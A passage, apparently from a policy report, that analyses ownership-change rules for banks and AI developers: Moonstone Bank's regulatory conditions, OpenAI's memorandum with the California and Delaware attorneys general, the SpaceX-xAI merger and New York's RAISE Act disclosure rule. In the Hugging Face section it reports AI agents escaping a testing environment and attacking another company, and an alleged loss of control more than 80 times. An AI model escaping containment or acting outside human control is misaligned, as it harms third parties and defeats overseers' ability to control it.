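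The FDIC had meanwhile tried to expand its own role by rule. When the Federal Reserve reviews an investor's notice of buying shares in a bank holding company, the FDIC doesn't require a separate notice, even if it supervises the company's bank. In July 2024, according to a JD Supra summary, the FDIC proposed to require advance notice of purchases of 10 percent or more of holding companies whose banks it supervises, and to let itself reject those purchases. Its main concern was the growing influence of large fund managers.

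The agency's board withdrew the proposal, along with two others, on March 3, 2025 (FDIC 2025), so the exemption stayed in place. The withdrawal did not cancel Vanguard's agreement, which was a separate document.

### A rural bank and its new owner

Farmington State Bank opened in 1887 and served a small farming community in eastern Washington. Jean Chalopin bought it in 2020 through a new company, FBH. Chalopin had helped create the cartoon *Inspector Gadget* and chaired Deltec, a bank in the Bahamas. Deltec's best-known customer was Tether, which issues a stablecoin (a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar).

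Regulators evidently saw the risk that he would turn it into a cryptocurrency bank. The blog bankregblog, in *Federal Reserve and Washington DFI Execute Enforcement Action with Moonstone Bank*, went through the conditions recited in the later enforcement order. They came in three rounds:

- In May 2020, Washington's Department of Financial Institutions required prior written approval for any change of senior management, business plan or significant operations for three years. FBH also had to stay committed to the bank's existing customers and the Farmington community for three years, and the bank had to hold more capital.
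- In September 2020, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco required FBH to give 30 days' notice before changing its business plan. Chalopin had to report each year on his Bahamian bank, and neither he nor his family could borrow from Farmington.
- In 2021, when Farmington joined the Federal Reserve System, the San Francisco bank told it to consult before changing its business plan in any way. It needed approval before adopting a strategy based on digital banking or digital assets.

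The Change in Bank Control Act played little or no part in these approvals, because it exempts purchases that need approval under the Bank Holding Company Act.

| Date | Step | Governing law |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Washington's conditions on Chalopin's purchase | State banking law |
| September 2020 | FBH becomes a bank holding company | Bank Holding Company Act |
| June 2021 | Farmington joins the Federal Reserve System | Federal Reserve Act and Regulation H |
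| January 2022 | FTX's affiliate buys shares in FBH | Either control law, if the stake had amounted to control |
| July 2023 | Cease-and-desist order | Apparently section 1818, which provides for such orders |

### A stake just under 10 percent

Farmington soon took the name Moonstone Bank. In January 2022, Alameda Research Ventures, part of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried's trading business, invested $11.5 million in FBH. After FTX collapsed that November, Moonstone Bank (2022) said that Alameda had bought less than 10 percent of the common shares, held no board seat and took no part in management. Protos' *The company that created Moonstone Bank is no more* put the stake at 9.9 percent and the bank's implied value at $115 million.

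That was about seven times the bank's total assets in early 2022. An ordinary bank is worth far less than its assets because it owes most of their value to depositors. Moonstone said investors had valued similar technology banks the same way.

The price mattered legally because it determined the size of Alameda's stake. If the parties had valued FBH at $46 million, including the new money, the same $11.5 million would have bought 25 percent. Alameda would then have had control under both federal laws and needed the Federal Reserve's approval. This is a problem even if nobody invents a false valuation, because when a young company has no market price, its owner and an investor have a lot of freedom to agree on one that keeps the investor's stake below 25 percent.

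Schwartz (2023) doubted the official figure in *The enduring mystery of Moonstone Bank*. Federal Reserve filings showed that the value of FBH's common stock had risen from $1.35 million to $13.4 million. He calculated from this that Alameda owned well over 80 percent of the equity, so the Federal Reserve should have presumed control. A bank employee could not explain the numbers to him, and the Federal Reserve declined to comment.

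His calculation probably overstates Alameda's stake. The increase of about $12 million is close to what Alameda paid, which suggests that the filings recorded the money investors had put in. A later investor who pays more per share than the founder did gets fewer shares for each dollar. Alameda could therefore have supplied most of the money and received only a tenth of the votes, so the filings don't disprove the 9.9 percent figure.

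The 10 percent line in the Change in Bank Control Act may not have limited Alameda's stake. Chalopin had owned all of FBH before the investment and still held far more than Alameda afterwards. Unless FBH had registered its shares, which a company with one shareholder has little reason to do, Alameda could have bought as much as 24 percent without triggering that Act's presumption. Alameda's advisers may have worried more about the Bank Holding Company Act, under which the Federal Reserve can find that a company holding less than 25 percent of a bank's votes has a controlling influence over it.

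Alameda's group was also a very large customer. The bank's assets grew from about $16.4 million in the first quarter of 2022 to nearly $100 million in the third, and at least $50 million of that came from FTX, according to Blockworks' *Alameda-backed Moonstone Bank Making a ‘Return to Its Roots’*. A small bank that gets half its assets from one customer has good reason to keep that customer happy, even if the customer owns no shares, and a percentage test doesn't measure that influence. The FDIC seems to have had this kind of influence in mind when it restricted Vanguard's business dealings with banks as well as its votes.

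No public evidence shows that Alameda directed the bank's change of business. By Moonstone's own account, Chalopin had wanted to build a new kind of bank since 2018. He controlled the bank throughout.

### The order and the closure

The bank broke the 2021 conditions. Without getting approval first, it signed a memorandum with another company to help design the technology for a new stablecoin in return for half of certain fees on creating and redeeming the tokens. It also took "material steps" to carry out the plan. The memorandum was not binding, but the condition covered changes of strategy with or without a binding contract.

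Moonstone publicized its new strategy. In October 2022, it issued a press release about a stablecoin partnership with Fluent Finance. A month later, it said that it aimed to serve digital asset and cannabis businesses and that it had stayed "in close communication with our regulators". If that was true, the regulators may have known about some of the changes for months.

Farmington gave up the Moonstone name and its cryptocurrency plans in January 2023, and in May it agreed to sell its loans and deposits to the Bank of Eastern Oregon. The Federal Reserve and Washington State did not issue their order until July, and they announced it on August 17. The Federal Reserve (2023) said that Farmington had improperly changed its business plan in 2022 without notifying its supervisors and getting their approval.

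News reports differed on which commitments the bank had broken. American Banker's *Fed hits FTX-backed Farmington State Bank with cease and desist* cited those from the 2020 purchase. S&P Global (2023) instead cited the limits from the 2021 membership approval, as did bankregblog, whose account follows the text of the order more closely. The order recited the 2020 commitments at length but did not find that FBH or Chalopin had broken them. It also did not name FTX or Alameda.

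The order set terms for the bank's closure. It barred dividends, required the bank to preserve its cash and records, and limited its activities to those needed to complete the sale. It did not cause the closure, although some headlines said that the Federal Reserve had shut the bank down. The sale agreement was made two months before the order. Regulators may still have encouraged the sale in private.

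The written conditions addressed the right risk and gave regulators an easy case once they had found the breach. They worked less well as an early warning because they relied on the bank to ask before it changed its plans. If it didn't ask, examiners had to discover the change themselves. A former Federal Reserve official told Schwartz that a bank this small had to file paperwork only twice a year. That was too seldom for a bank whose assets grew sixfold in two quarters, and regulators worried enough to impose special conditions could also have asked for special reports.

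The depositors were safe because the Bank of Eastern Oregon took over their accounts. Farmington State Bank closed on August 31, 2023, and the Federal Reserve (2024) lifted the order the following February because the bank no longer existed. FBH's promise to the Farmington community covered only three years. If that period began with Washington's approval in May 2020, it ended in May 2023, the month the bank agreed to sell.

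## OpenAI's recapitalization and the attorneys general

OpenAI, unlike Farmington State Bank, had no charter that a regulator could attach conditions to. It still negotiated for more than a year with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, before it restructured its ownership in October 2025. Neither regulates AI, but state attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's parent is one. In return for not opposing the plan, they obtained commitments on safety and control, including 21 days' notice before the parent consents to a change in control of the company.

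### Why a charity needs a supervisor

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' returns. By late 2024, investors had put in another $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI adopted a structure with shares and no cap on returns, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

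A charity's directors can't simply hand its property to investors, but the people it exists to help usually can't sue to stop them, so the attorney general acts for them. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets under a state law that also covers charities incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation argued that this law clearly covered OpenAI, because OpenAI had built up its assets in California and had little contact with Delaware.

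OpenAI's first plan would have removed the nonprofit from control of the business. After pressure from Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta, the company said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider interests besides those of its shareholders. Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis, to study the terms. Bonta was prepared to sue before he reached an agreement, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Pledge To Stay In California Helped Clear Path*.

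The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group, a stake worth $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 percent, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure* reported.

The two attorneys general had bargaining power for much the same reason the FCC does in a merger. Investors were waiting, and a state lawsuit could have delayed the deal for years. Some of the terms look like results of that bargaining. For example, OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California. That does little for a charity whose beneficiaries live everywhere, but Bonta's authority over a Delaware nonprofit depends on its presence in his state, so a move could have weakened his claim to supervise it.

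### What the California memorandum requires

Bonta's terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which has 28 numbered paragraphs.

The nonprofit controls OpenAI Group through its Class N shares. Under paragraph 2, as long as it holds those shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, so it doesn't need to own most of the company to control it. But it has no duty to keep the shares, because the same paragraph lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give them up.

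Paragraph 7 requires OpenAI Group to get the nonprofit's written approval before it sells material assets, changes the mission in its charter or agrees to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in startup charters usually covers a merger or the sale of the whole company. With some exceptions, OpenAI Group also needs approval to create new shares that can vote on directors. These requirements, too, apply only while the nonprofit holds Class N shares.

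Paragraph 8, one of several on safety, requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The critics' group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important concession the officials won.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board:

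- Under paragraph 9, the committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The nonprofit and OpenAI Group must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors see. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.
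- Under paragraph 11, the committee can order safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance of any material change to this authority.

On paper, this is stronger than a safety framework that the developer can rewrite on its own. But these paragraphs give the committee powers without specifying when it must use them.

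Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to notify the attorney general in writing at least 21 days before it consents to a change in control of OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts to review the proposal and requires the nonprofit to pay the reasonable costs. It also says that a notice lacking required information doesn't count as filed, so an incomplete notice doesn't start the 21-day period.

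The memorandum is hard for OpenAI to get out of. Paragraph 27 allows termination only if both sides agree in writing, and the memorandum has no end date, unlike most of Comcast's merger conditions. Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

Delaware's terms, which Jennings attached to a Statement of No Objection, are similar. The table compares the memorandum with the conditions she announced.

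| Subject | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Control of OpenAI Group | Nonprofit appoints and can remove directors while it holds Class N shares | Nonprofit appoints and can remove directors |
| Safety decisions | Directors consider only the mission | Directors consider only the mission |
| Power to halt a release | Safety and Security Committee | Safety and Security Committee |
| Directors who serve only the nonprofit | Two within a year, including the committee's chair | Two within a year, including the committee's chair |
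| Notice to the attorney general | 21 days before the nonprofit consents to listed changes | Advance notice of significant changes in governance |
| Headquarters | California | No condition announced |

Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, reported that the 21-day notice goes to both offices.

### How the notice would work in a sale

Suppose Birch, the invented buyer from the first section, wanted to take over OpenAI. It could buy all of OpenAI Group's ordinary shares and still not choose the directors, because the nonprofit would hold the Class N shares. To gain control, Birch would have to persuade the nonprofit's board.

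The board can refuse Birch's offer. In 2025, before the memorandum, OpenAI rejected Elon Musk's unsolicited $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*. Under the memorandum, the attorney general would hear about Birch's offer only if the nonprofit intended to accept it.

He would then have three weeks to decide what to do. If he did nothing, the nonprofit could consent. The memorandum wouldn't let him forbid the sale, even if he thought Birch was unfit. Paragraph 20 mentions the cost of "making the determination", which sounds like a ruling, but the memorandum doesn't say what he would determine or what would follow from it.

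The attorney general would have to sue to stop the sale. His best argument would probably be that the nonprofit's directors were breaching their duty to the mission by consenting to it. Birch's safety record would be relevant only as evidence about the directors' judgment. A banking agency that objects to a buyer can disapprove the purchase on its own authority and leave the buyer to appeal, whereas the attorney general would have to persuade a judge before the sale closed.

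The 21-day notice is itself only a filing rule. It has more force than most because charity law gives the attorney general grounds to sue, and a buyer's lenders may not want to close a deal that a state is challenging in court. The threat of a lawsuit was enough to change OpenAI's plans in 2025, but it would work less well against a buyer that has plenty of cash and is willing to litigate.

### Who would still be bound afterwards

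Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum, and paragraph 23 limits its terms to them. OpenAI Group is not a party, although some paragraphs describe what it will do. The FCC extended Comcast's conditions to its "successors and assigns", but the memorandum has no similar general clause.

If Birch bought control with the nonprofit's consent, the nonprofit would remain bound by an agreement about a company it no longer controlled. It would lose its power to appoint directors and its veto over charter changes when it gave up the Class N shares. The rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions would remain in force after the sale because it is in OpenAI Group's charter, but Birch could then amend the charter without asking the nonprofit. If the nonprofit merged into another organization, the Delaware merger rule would probably transfer its obligations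 to the surviving organization.

The gap is wider for asset sales. OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's approval to sell material assets such as a model's weights, but paragraph 19 does not list asset sales among the events that require notice to the attorney general. The attorney general might learn of a sale only afterwards, unless it also counted as a change in control, which the memorandum does not define. After the sale, Birch would own the weights but would not be subject to OpenAI's charter, safety committee or agreement with California. The sale would be the same as Alder's, except that a charity's board would have to approve it first.

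### The same people on two boards

When the restructuring closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of OpenAI Group. The nonprofit can hire and fire the company's directors, but its board members would mostly be firing themselves. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize opposition to the plan, told Obsolete that this overlap significantly undermined the nonprofit's power.

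Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* quoted Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, who saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest". The memorandum requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but it lets the board decide which directors qualify. By Obsolete's count, four of the eight were plausibly not independent. One was the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the other three ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or stood to gain from its growth.

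EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California civic groups, wanted the attorneys general to move OpenAI's assets to an independent charity. It pointed to Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. This remedy would have protected the charity's money better than the 2025 deal did, but it might have done less for safety, because an independent foundation without Class N shares could not stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

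Some critics gave the officials partial credit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, argued in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that the end of exclusive nonprofit control was a "poignant loss" for the public, but that the attorneys general had forced major concessions.

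Both offices answered that they could still act. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings spoke of an ongoing duty to hold the company accountable. In paragraph 28 of the memorandum, Bonta "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". Under paragraph 22, his decision not to object depends on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts. If the company misled him, he could reopen the matter, but unwinding the restructuring would be much harder after investors had put in tens of billions of dollars.

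### Lawsuits and a new director

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, tried to undo the restructuring. In 2025 he and Shivon Zilis asked California for relator status, which lets a private person sue in the state's name. The state refused, as OpenAI told the federal court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Bonta's office did not see how Musk's case served the public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025).

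Musk continued to sue in his own name. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) quotes his lawyer as saying, after the October agreements, that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct". In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, including one for breach of charitable trust. His lawyer promised to appeal, according to Associated Press' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). Because the ruling was based on timing, it doesn't show that the restructuring was lawful.

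The trial also gave critics new material. That month EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any stock offering, and check whether the boards were independent enough. According to ArcaMax, the coalition said in its letter that Altman and other OpenAI insiders owned shares in Cerebras, a chip company that does business with OpenAI, and argued that state rules on self-dealing applied. Bonta has not publicly reopened the agreement.

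OpenAI has kept at least one promise that is easy to check, which was to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board within one year. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, called this "the bare minimum" because the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards. That count is correct, but the agreement required only two separate directors.

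There is no public sign that OpenAI has given notice under paragraph 19, or that either attorney general has gone to court to enforce the October 2025 terms.

### The Hugging Face case

Bonta has sued OpenAI over a separate incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

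The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The attorney general wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he challenges. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published its findings.

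Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could also use against a developer that no charity controls. The memorandum would have been an awkward basis for the suit because it sets no penalties, and an accident during testing does not obviously breach a promise that a committee will have the power to halt releases. A license could have directly required the developer to keep test systems isolated, which would have given the state a simpler case.

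The memorandum doesn't seem to have kept Bonta well informed either. Under paragraph 18, senior OpenAI Group staff must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations. Yet his complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The complaint also says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The memorandum gives Bonta no inspectors like the NRC's and no right to enter OpenAI's offices.

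### Selling shares to the public

The restructuring made it easier for OpenAI to list its shares on a stock exchange. The company filed confidential paperwork for an offering in June 2026 without settling on a date (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Altman has since ruled out a 2026 listing, calling it "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety (NPR, 2026, *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records*).

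A stock market listing would not necessarily trigger the 21-day notice. OpenAI Group could sell ordinary shares to millions of people while the nonprofit kept its Class N shares and continued to choose the directors. The nonprofit would have to notify Bonta only if the offering involved one of the specified changes, such as a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares.

Public shareholders would probably add to the pressure for profit, and nine of the nonprofit's directors would face that pressure as members of the company's board. But a public offering would give the attorneys general another chance to bargain. A company about to sell shares wants no unresolved dispute with a state, and EyesOnOpenAI has already described the doubts about the 2025 deal as a potential liability for investors.

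### Developers with no charitable parent

None of this would help with the sale of a developer that had never been part of a charity. An attorney general who supervises charitable assets can ask whether a nonprofit's directors are using them for their stated purpose. Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic have no charitable parent, so their directors have no charitable purpose to serve. Anthropic, like OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit scholar writing in Business Standard pointed out that the board of such a company decides how to weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders.

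OpenAI came under this supervision because its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Other founders who have watched its dealings with Bonta and Jennings now have a good reason to start an ordinary company instead. OpenAI's nonprofit could also give up control of the company one day. The attorneys general would still supervise the nonprofit's money, because it would remain a charity, but they would have much less influence over the models.

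Consumer law applies more broadly, since it can punish a developer that misleads the public about its safeguards, whoever owns the company. On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law that Bonta used four days later. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites attacks and other incidents in which AI models acted without human control. But a law like this doesn't require a buyer to seek approval before a sale or to keep the seller's promises afterwards.

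## An AI developer changes owner: SpaceX, xAI and New York's filing rule

xAI had no charitable parent when SpaceX bought it in February 2026, so no attorney general had the hold over the sale that Bonta and Jennings had over OpenAI's restructuring. xAI makes the Grok chatbot and the models behind it, and it owns the social network X. Elon Musk founded it and was chief executive of both companies. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which gives the combined figure reported by Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*.

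SpaceX and xAI signed their merger agreement on Saturday, January 31, and completed the deal the following Monday, according to Nevada records described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*. By comparison, someone who wants to buy 10 percent of a small bank may have to give regulators 60 days' notice.

### A merger in two steps

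SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) sets out two mergers, one immediately after the other. In the first, a new SpaceX subsidiary merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., the xAI group's parent company, which survived as a subsidiary of SpaceX. This was a reverse triangular merger, like the one in *Meso Scale*. In the second merger, X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into another new SpaceX subsidiary, a limited-liability company that took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

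The xAI business survived as a subsidiary, as news reports said, but the company at the top of it is new. Unlike the license holder in *Meso Scale*, the old top company, X.AI Holdings Corp., no longer exists, so its contracts must have passed to the LLC. A partner whose contract prohibited assignment "by operation of law" would have a better argument than Meso Scale did. Companies lower down in the xAI group kept their contracts because only their parent changed.

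SpaceX also did not have to repay xAI's debts, because xAI remained a separate company. xAI owed at least $12 billion inherited from X, plus several billion more borrowed since, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX’s xAI merger keeps legal liability and debt at arm’s length*, which relayed a Reuters report.

xAI's lenders had a clause that could force early repayment after a change in control, which is the protection that the testing institute in the Alder example lacked. But the clause made an exception for xAI's principal investor and his affiliates. The principal investor was Musk, and an analyst at the research firm CreditSights told Reuters that SpaceX would presumably count as his affiliate.

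In the first merger, the agreement also replaced xAI's bylaws and directors with those of SpaceX's new subsidiary. If xAI's old bylaws had set up a safety committee, it would have ceased to exist on the day of the merger unless SpaceX's lawyers had copied it into the new bylaws.

A buyer usually makes the seller vouch for anything that could cost the buyer money later. xAI vouched for its organization, its share capital and its authority to make the deal, but the agreement has no section on its models or how it tests them. SpaceX probably saw no need for one, since its chief executive already ran xAI. An outside buyer would have had a commercial reason to look into xAI's safety record, even if no regulator required it.

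### Who looked at the deal

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act generally requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of large acquisitions and wait before closing. SpaceX may not have had to do this when it bought xAI. Consilium Law, a little-known legal website, points to an exemption for deals in which the buyer and the seller are the same "person", which means an ultimate owner and everything that owner controls. The exemption would apply if Musk controlled both companies as antitrust law defines control. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as "under common control", but it uses the phrase to explain its accounts, and the antitrust rules have their own test.

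Some investors did have to file. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, so Tesla, which had invested in xAI, ended up with a small stake in SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the government had cleared this conversion and that transactions above $133.9 million require a filing. The Federal Trade Commission's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) lists Tesla and five investment funds, all with Musk as the other party. The FTC and the Justice Department ended the waiting periods early, in mid-March, and said they did not intend to act. Antitrust law may have required a review of Tesla's small stake in SpaceX but not of SpaceX's purchase of all of xAI.

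Other authorities were dealing with the two companies for different reasons. *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026) reported that Bonta had demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes. His demand concerned Grok's output, and he could have made it whoever owned xAI.

The Securities and Exchange Commission received the merger agreement months later, as an exhibit to SpaceX's application to sell shares to the public. The commission makes companies disclose risks to investors but does not judge whether the business is good. SpaceX told investors that its AI business "is being integrated into our organization" and that its strategy "is still developing". A safety regulator would have wanted to know whether the integration would change who tests Grok or who can delay a release.

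No law required any of these authorities to decide whether SpaceX was fit to own an AI developer or would keep xAI's safety commitments. xAI could still change any voluntary promises it had published, and SpaceX now controlled xAI.

The sale arguably changed little, because Musk ran xAI before and after it. If xAI had held a radio license, the FCC would probably have treated the sale as pro forma, since ultimate control stayed with Musk. If it had held a nuclear license, however, the NRC would have expected a full application, because it counts a new holding company above a licensee as an indirect transfer.

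The NRC's approach seems better for an AI developer, because the same person may run a company differently when its circumstances change. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, while its satellite internet business made $4.4 billion. The NRC would have asked where the money for xAI's safety duties would come from and how much of the workforce was staying. The merger agreement converted employees' unvested xAI shares into SpaceX shares on the same terms, which gave them a reason to stay, but no regulator had to find out whether the people who tested Grok stayed.

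### SpaceX's own radio licenses

The FCC, which has power over changes in control, licenses SpaceX's satellites. SpaceX told investors that without these licenses it "cannot generally offer connectivity services". The FCC's consent rule applies when a license or control of its holder is transferred, but in this deal the license holder was the buyer. SpaceX kept its licenses, and Musk kept control of SpaceX even though xAI's shareholders received some SpaceX stock. The rule does not require a license holder to ask the FCC before buying another business.

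If xAI had bought SpaceX instead, the two companies would have needed the FCC's consent, if only on the short form, because the company holding the licenses would have had a new parent. The same rockets, satellites and computers would still have ended up in one group under the same man.

The FCC had other opportunities to question SpaceX. At the time of the merger, SpaceX was seeking permission for a system of orbital data centers and wanted the agency to waive some of its usual procedures, according to TechInformed. That application was separate from the purchase of xAI. The FCC also reviewed SpaceX's qualifications when it approved the EchoStar sale in May, but it was judging the company as a holder of radio licenses.

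The FCC could in principle have used either case to bargain for a promise about Grok. But such a promise, like Comcast's announcements on childhood obesity, would have had little to do with radio, and the agency has no obvious expertise in testing AI models.

### New York's disclosure statement

New York will soon require large AI developers to report a sale like this one. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and one part of it looks a lot like a licensing law. That part, section 1428 of the General Business Law (*Large frontier developer disclosure*), forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. Developers file the statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, and they share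 the office's running costs.

The statement gives the developer's names, its addresses and three people to contact. A private company must also list everyone who has owned 5 percent or more of it at any time in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only those who own 50 percent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model gets a new owner or the reported information changes materially.

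Section 1428 is still only a filing rule. A developer can satisfy it by submitting accurate information and paying its share of the costs, whereas a license requires a regulator's decision. The section sets no financial, competence or honesty standards for a new owner. The office cannot refuse a buyer, attach conditions to the sale or revoke anything afterwards, and the developer does not have to give notice before the sale closes. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the law does not clearly require it to publish their owners' names.

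The penalties are also small. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. For comparison, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or about $1,000 every two seconds, for computing power.

A developer might face a larger penalty than this. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for each later one, if a large developer fails to transmit a document that the Act requires. A disclosure statement appears to be such a document. But even the larger penalty applies only to a failure to file properly. Section 1428 does not restrict who can buy a developer that files on time.

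The office could use regulations to make the filing more useful. The Act lets it decide what information the statement must contain and consider extra reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could probably make a new owner describe its plans for the model and list the old owner's safety commitments it would keep, and it could then penalize false answers. A regulation that let the office reject buyers would be much harder to defend in court, because the legislature gave it no grounds for rejecting anyone.

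### The xAI deal under the New York law

If the Act had been in force in February 2026, xAI would have been a large frontier developer, provided it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It probably had, since SpaceX describes it as the first company to run a gigawatt-scale training cluster. xAI would have met the $500 million revenue test even before the sale, because the Act counts the revenue of affiliates, including companies under common control. SpaceX's satellite internet business alone brought in many times that amount in 2025.

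xAI would have had to renew its statement when the deal closed. It is debatable whether Grok itself got a new owner, because that depends on which company in the group owned it. If X.AI Holdings Corp. did, the second merger moved the model to the new LLC, but if a company further down did, its owner stayed the same. xAI would have had to file in either case, because SpaceX now owned all of it, and that was surely a material change to the list of owners.

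The new statement would have named SpaceX, Musk and anyone else who owned at least 5 percent of xAI through SpaceX. The office could already have learned most of this from Musk's announcement, and it would have had no decision to make when the statement arrived.

A stock market listing would then have shortened the list of owners, because the 50 percent threshold applies once the ultimate parent is publicly traded. SpaceX would still be listed as the owner of all of xAI, but the person who controls SpaceX might not be listed. SpaceX planned to have two classes of stock after its share offering, with one vote for each Class A share and ten for each Class B share. If Class B shares make up a fraction *x* of the total, they carry most of the votes when 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, which means when *x* is above one eleventh, or about 9 percent. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of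 the board.

Someone could therefore control a company like this with far less than half of its stock. New York's law requires developers to disclose the owners of a 50 percent "interest" but doesn't specify whether this means votes or shares. If it means shares, a publicly traded developer could leave its controlling shareholder off the form. The omission would hide nothing in SpaceX's case, since Musk's control is disclosed on the cover of its prospectus, but the rule is poorly designed for a law meant to tell the state who owns AI developers. The Change in Bank Control Act avoids the problem because its test for control is based on votes and actual power over the bank.

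Other parts of the New York law would have given xAI's safety framework some protection. xAI would have had to keep following the framework after the sale, and the attorney general could have sought penalties if it didn't. But the law would not have prevented SpaceX from having xAI weaken the framework, although xAI would have had to publish the change.

### A buyer that has never trained a model

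The law works worst for an asset sale like Alder's. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. If Birch has never trained one, buying Alder's weights does not make it a frontier developer. Birch could run the model in New York without a disclosure statement or a safety framework. It also would not have to report serious accidents, because that duty, too, falls only on frontier developers.

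Section 1428 does refer to sales of this kind, since it requires a developer to renew its statement when ownership of the model passes to someone else. But only Alder, which would no longer have the model, would have a statement to renew. The section requires only information about the developer and its owners, so Alder's new statement would not have to mention Birch unless the office asked for more.

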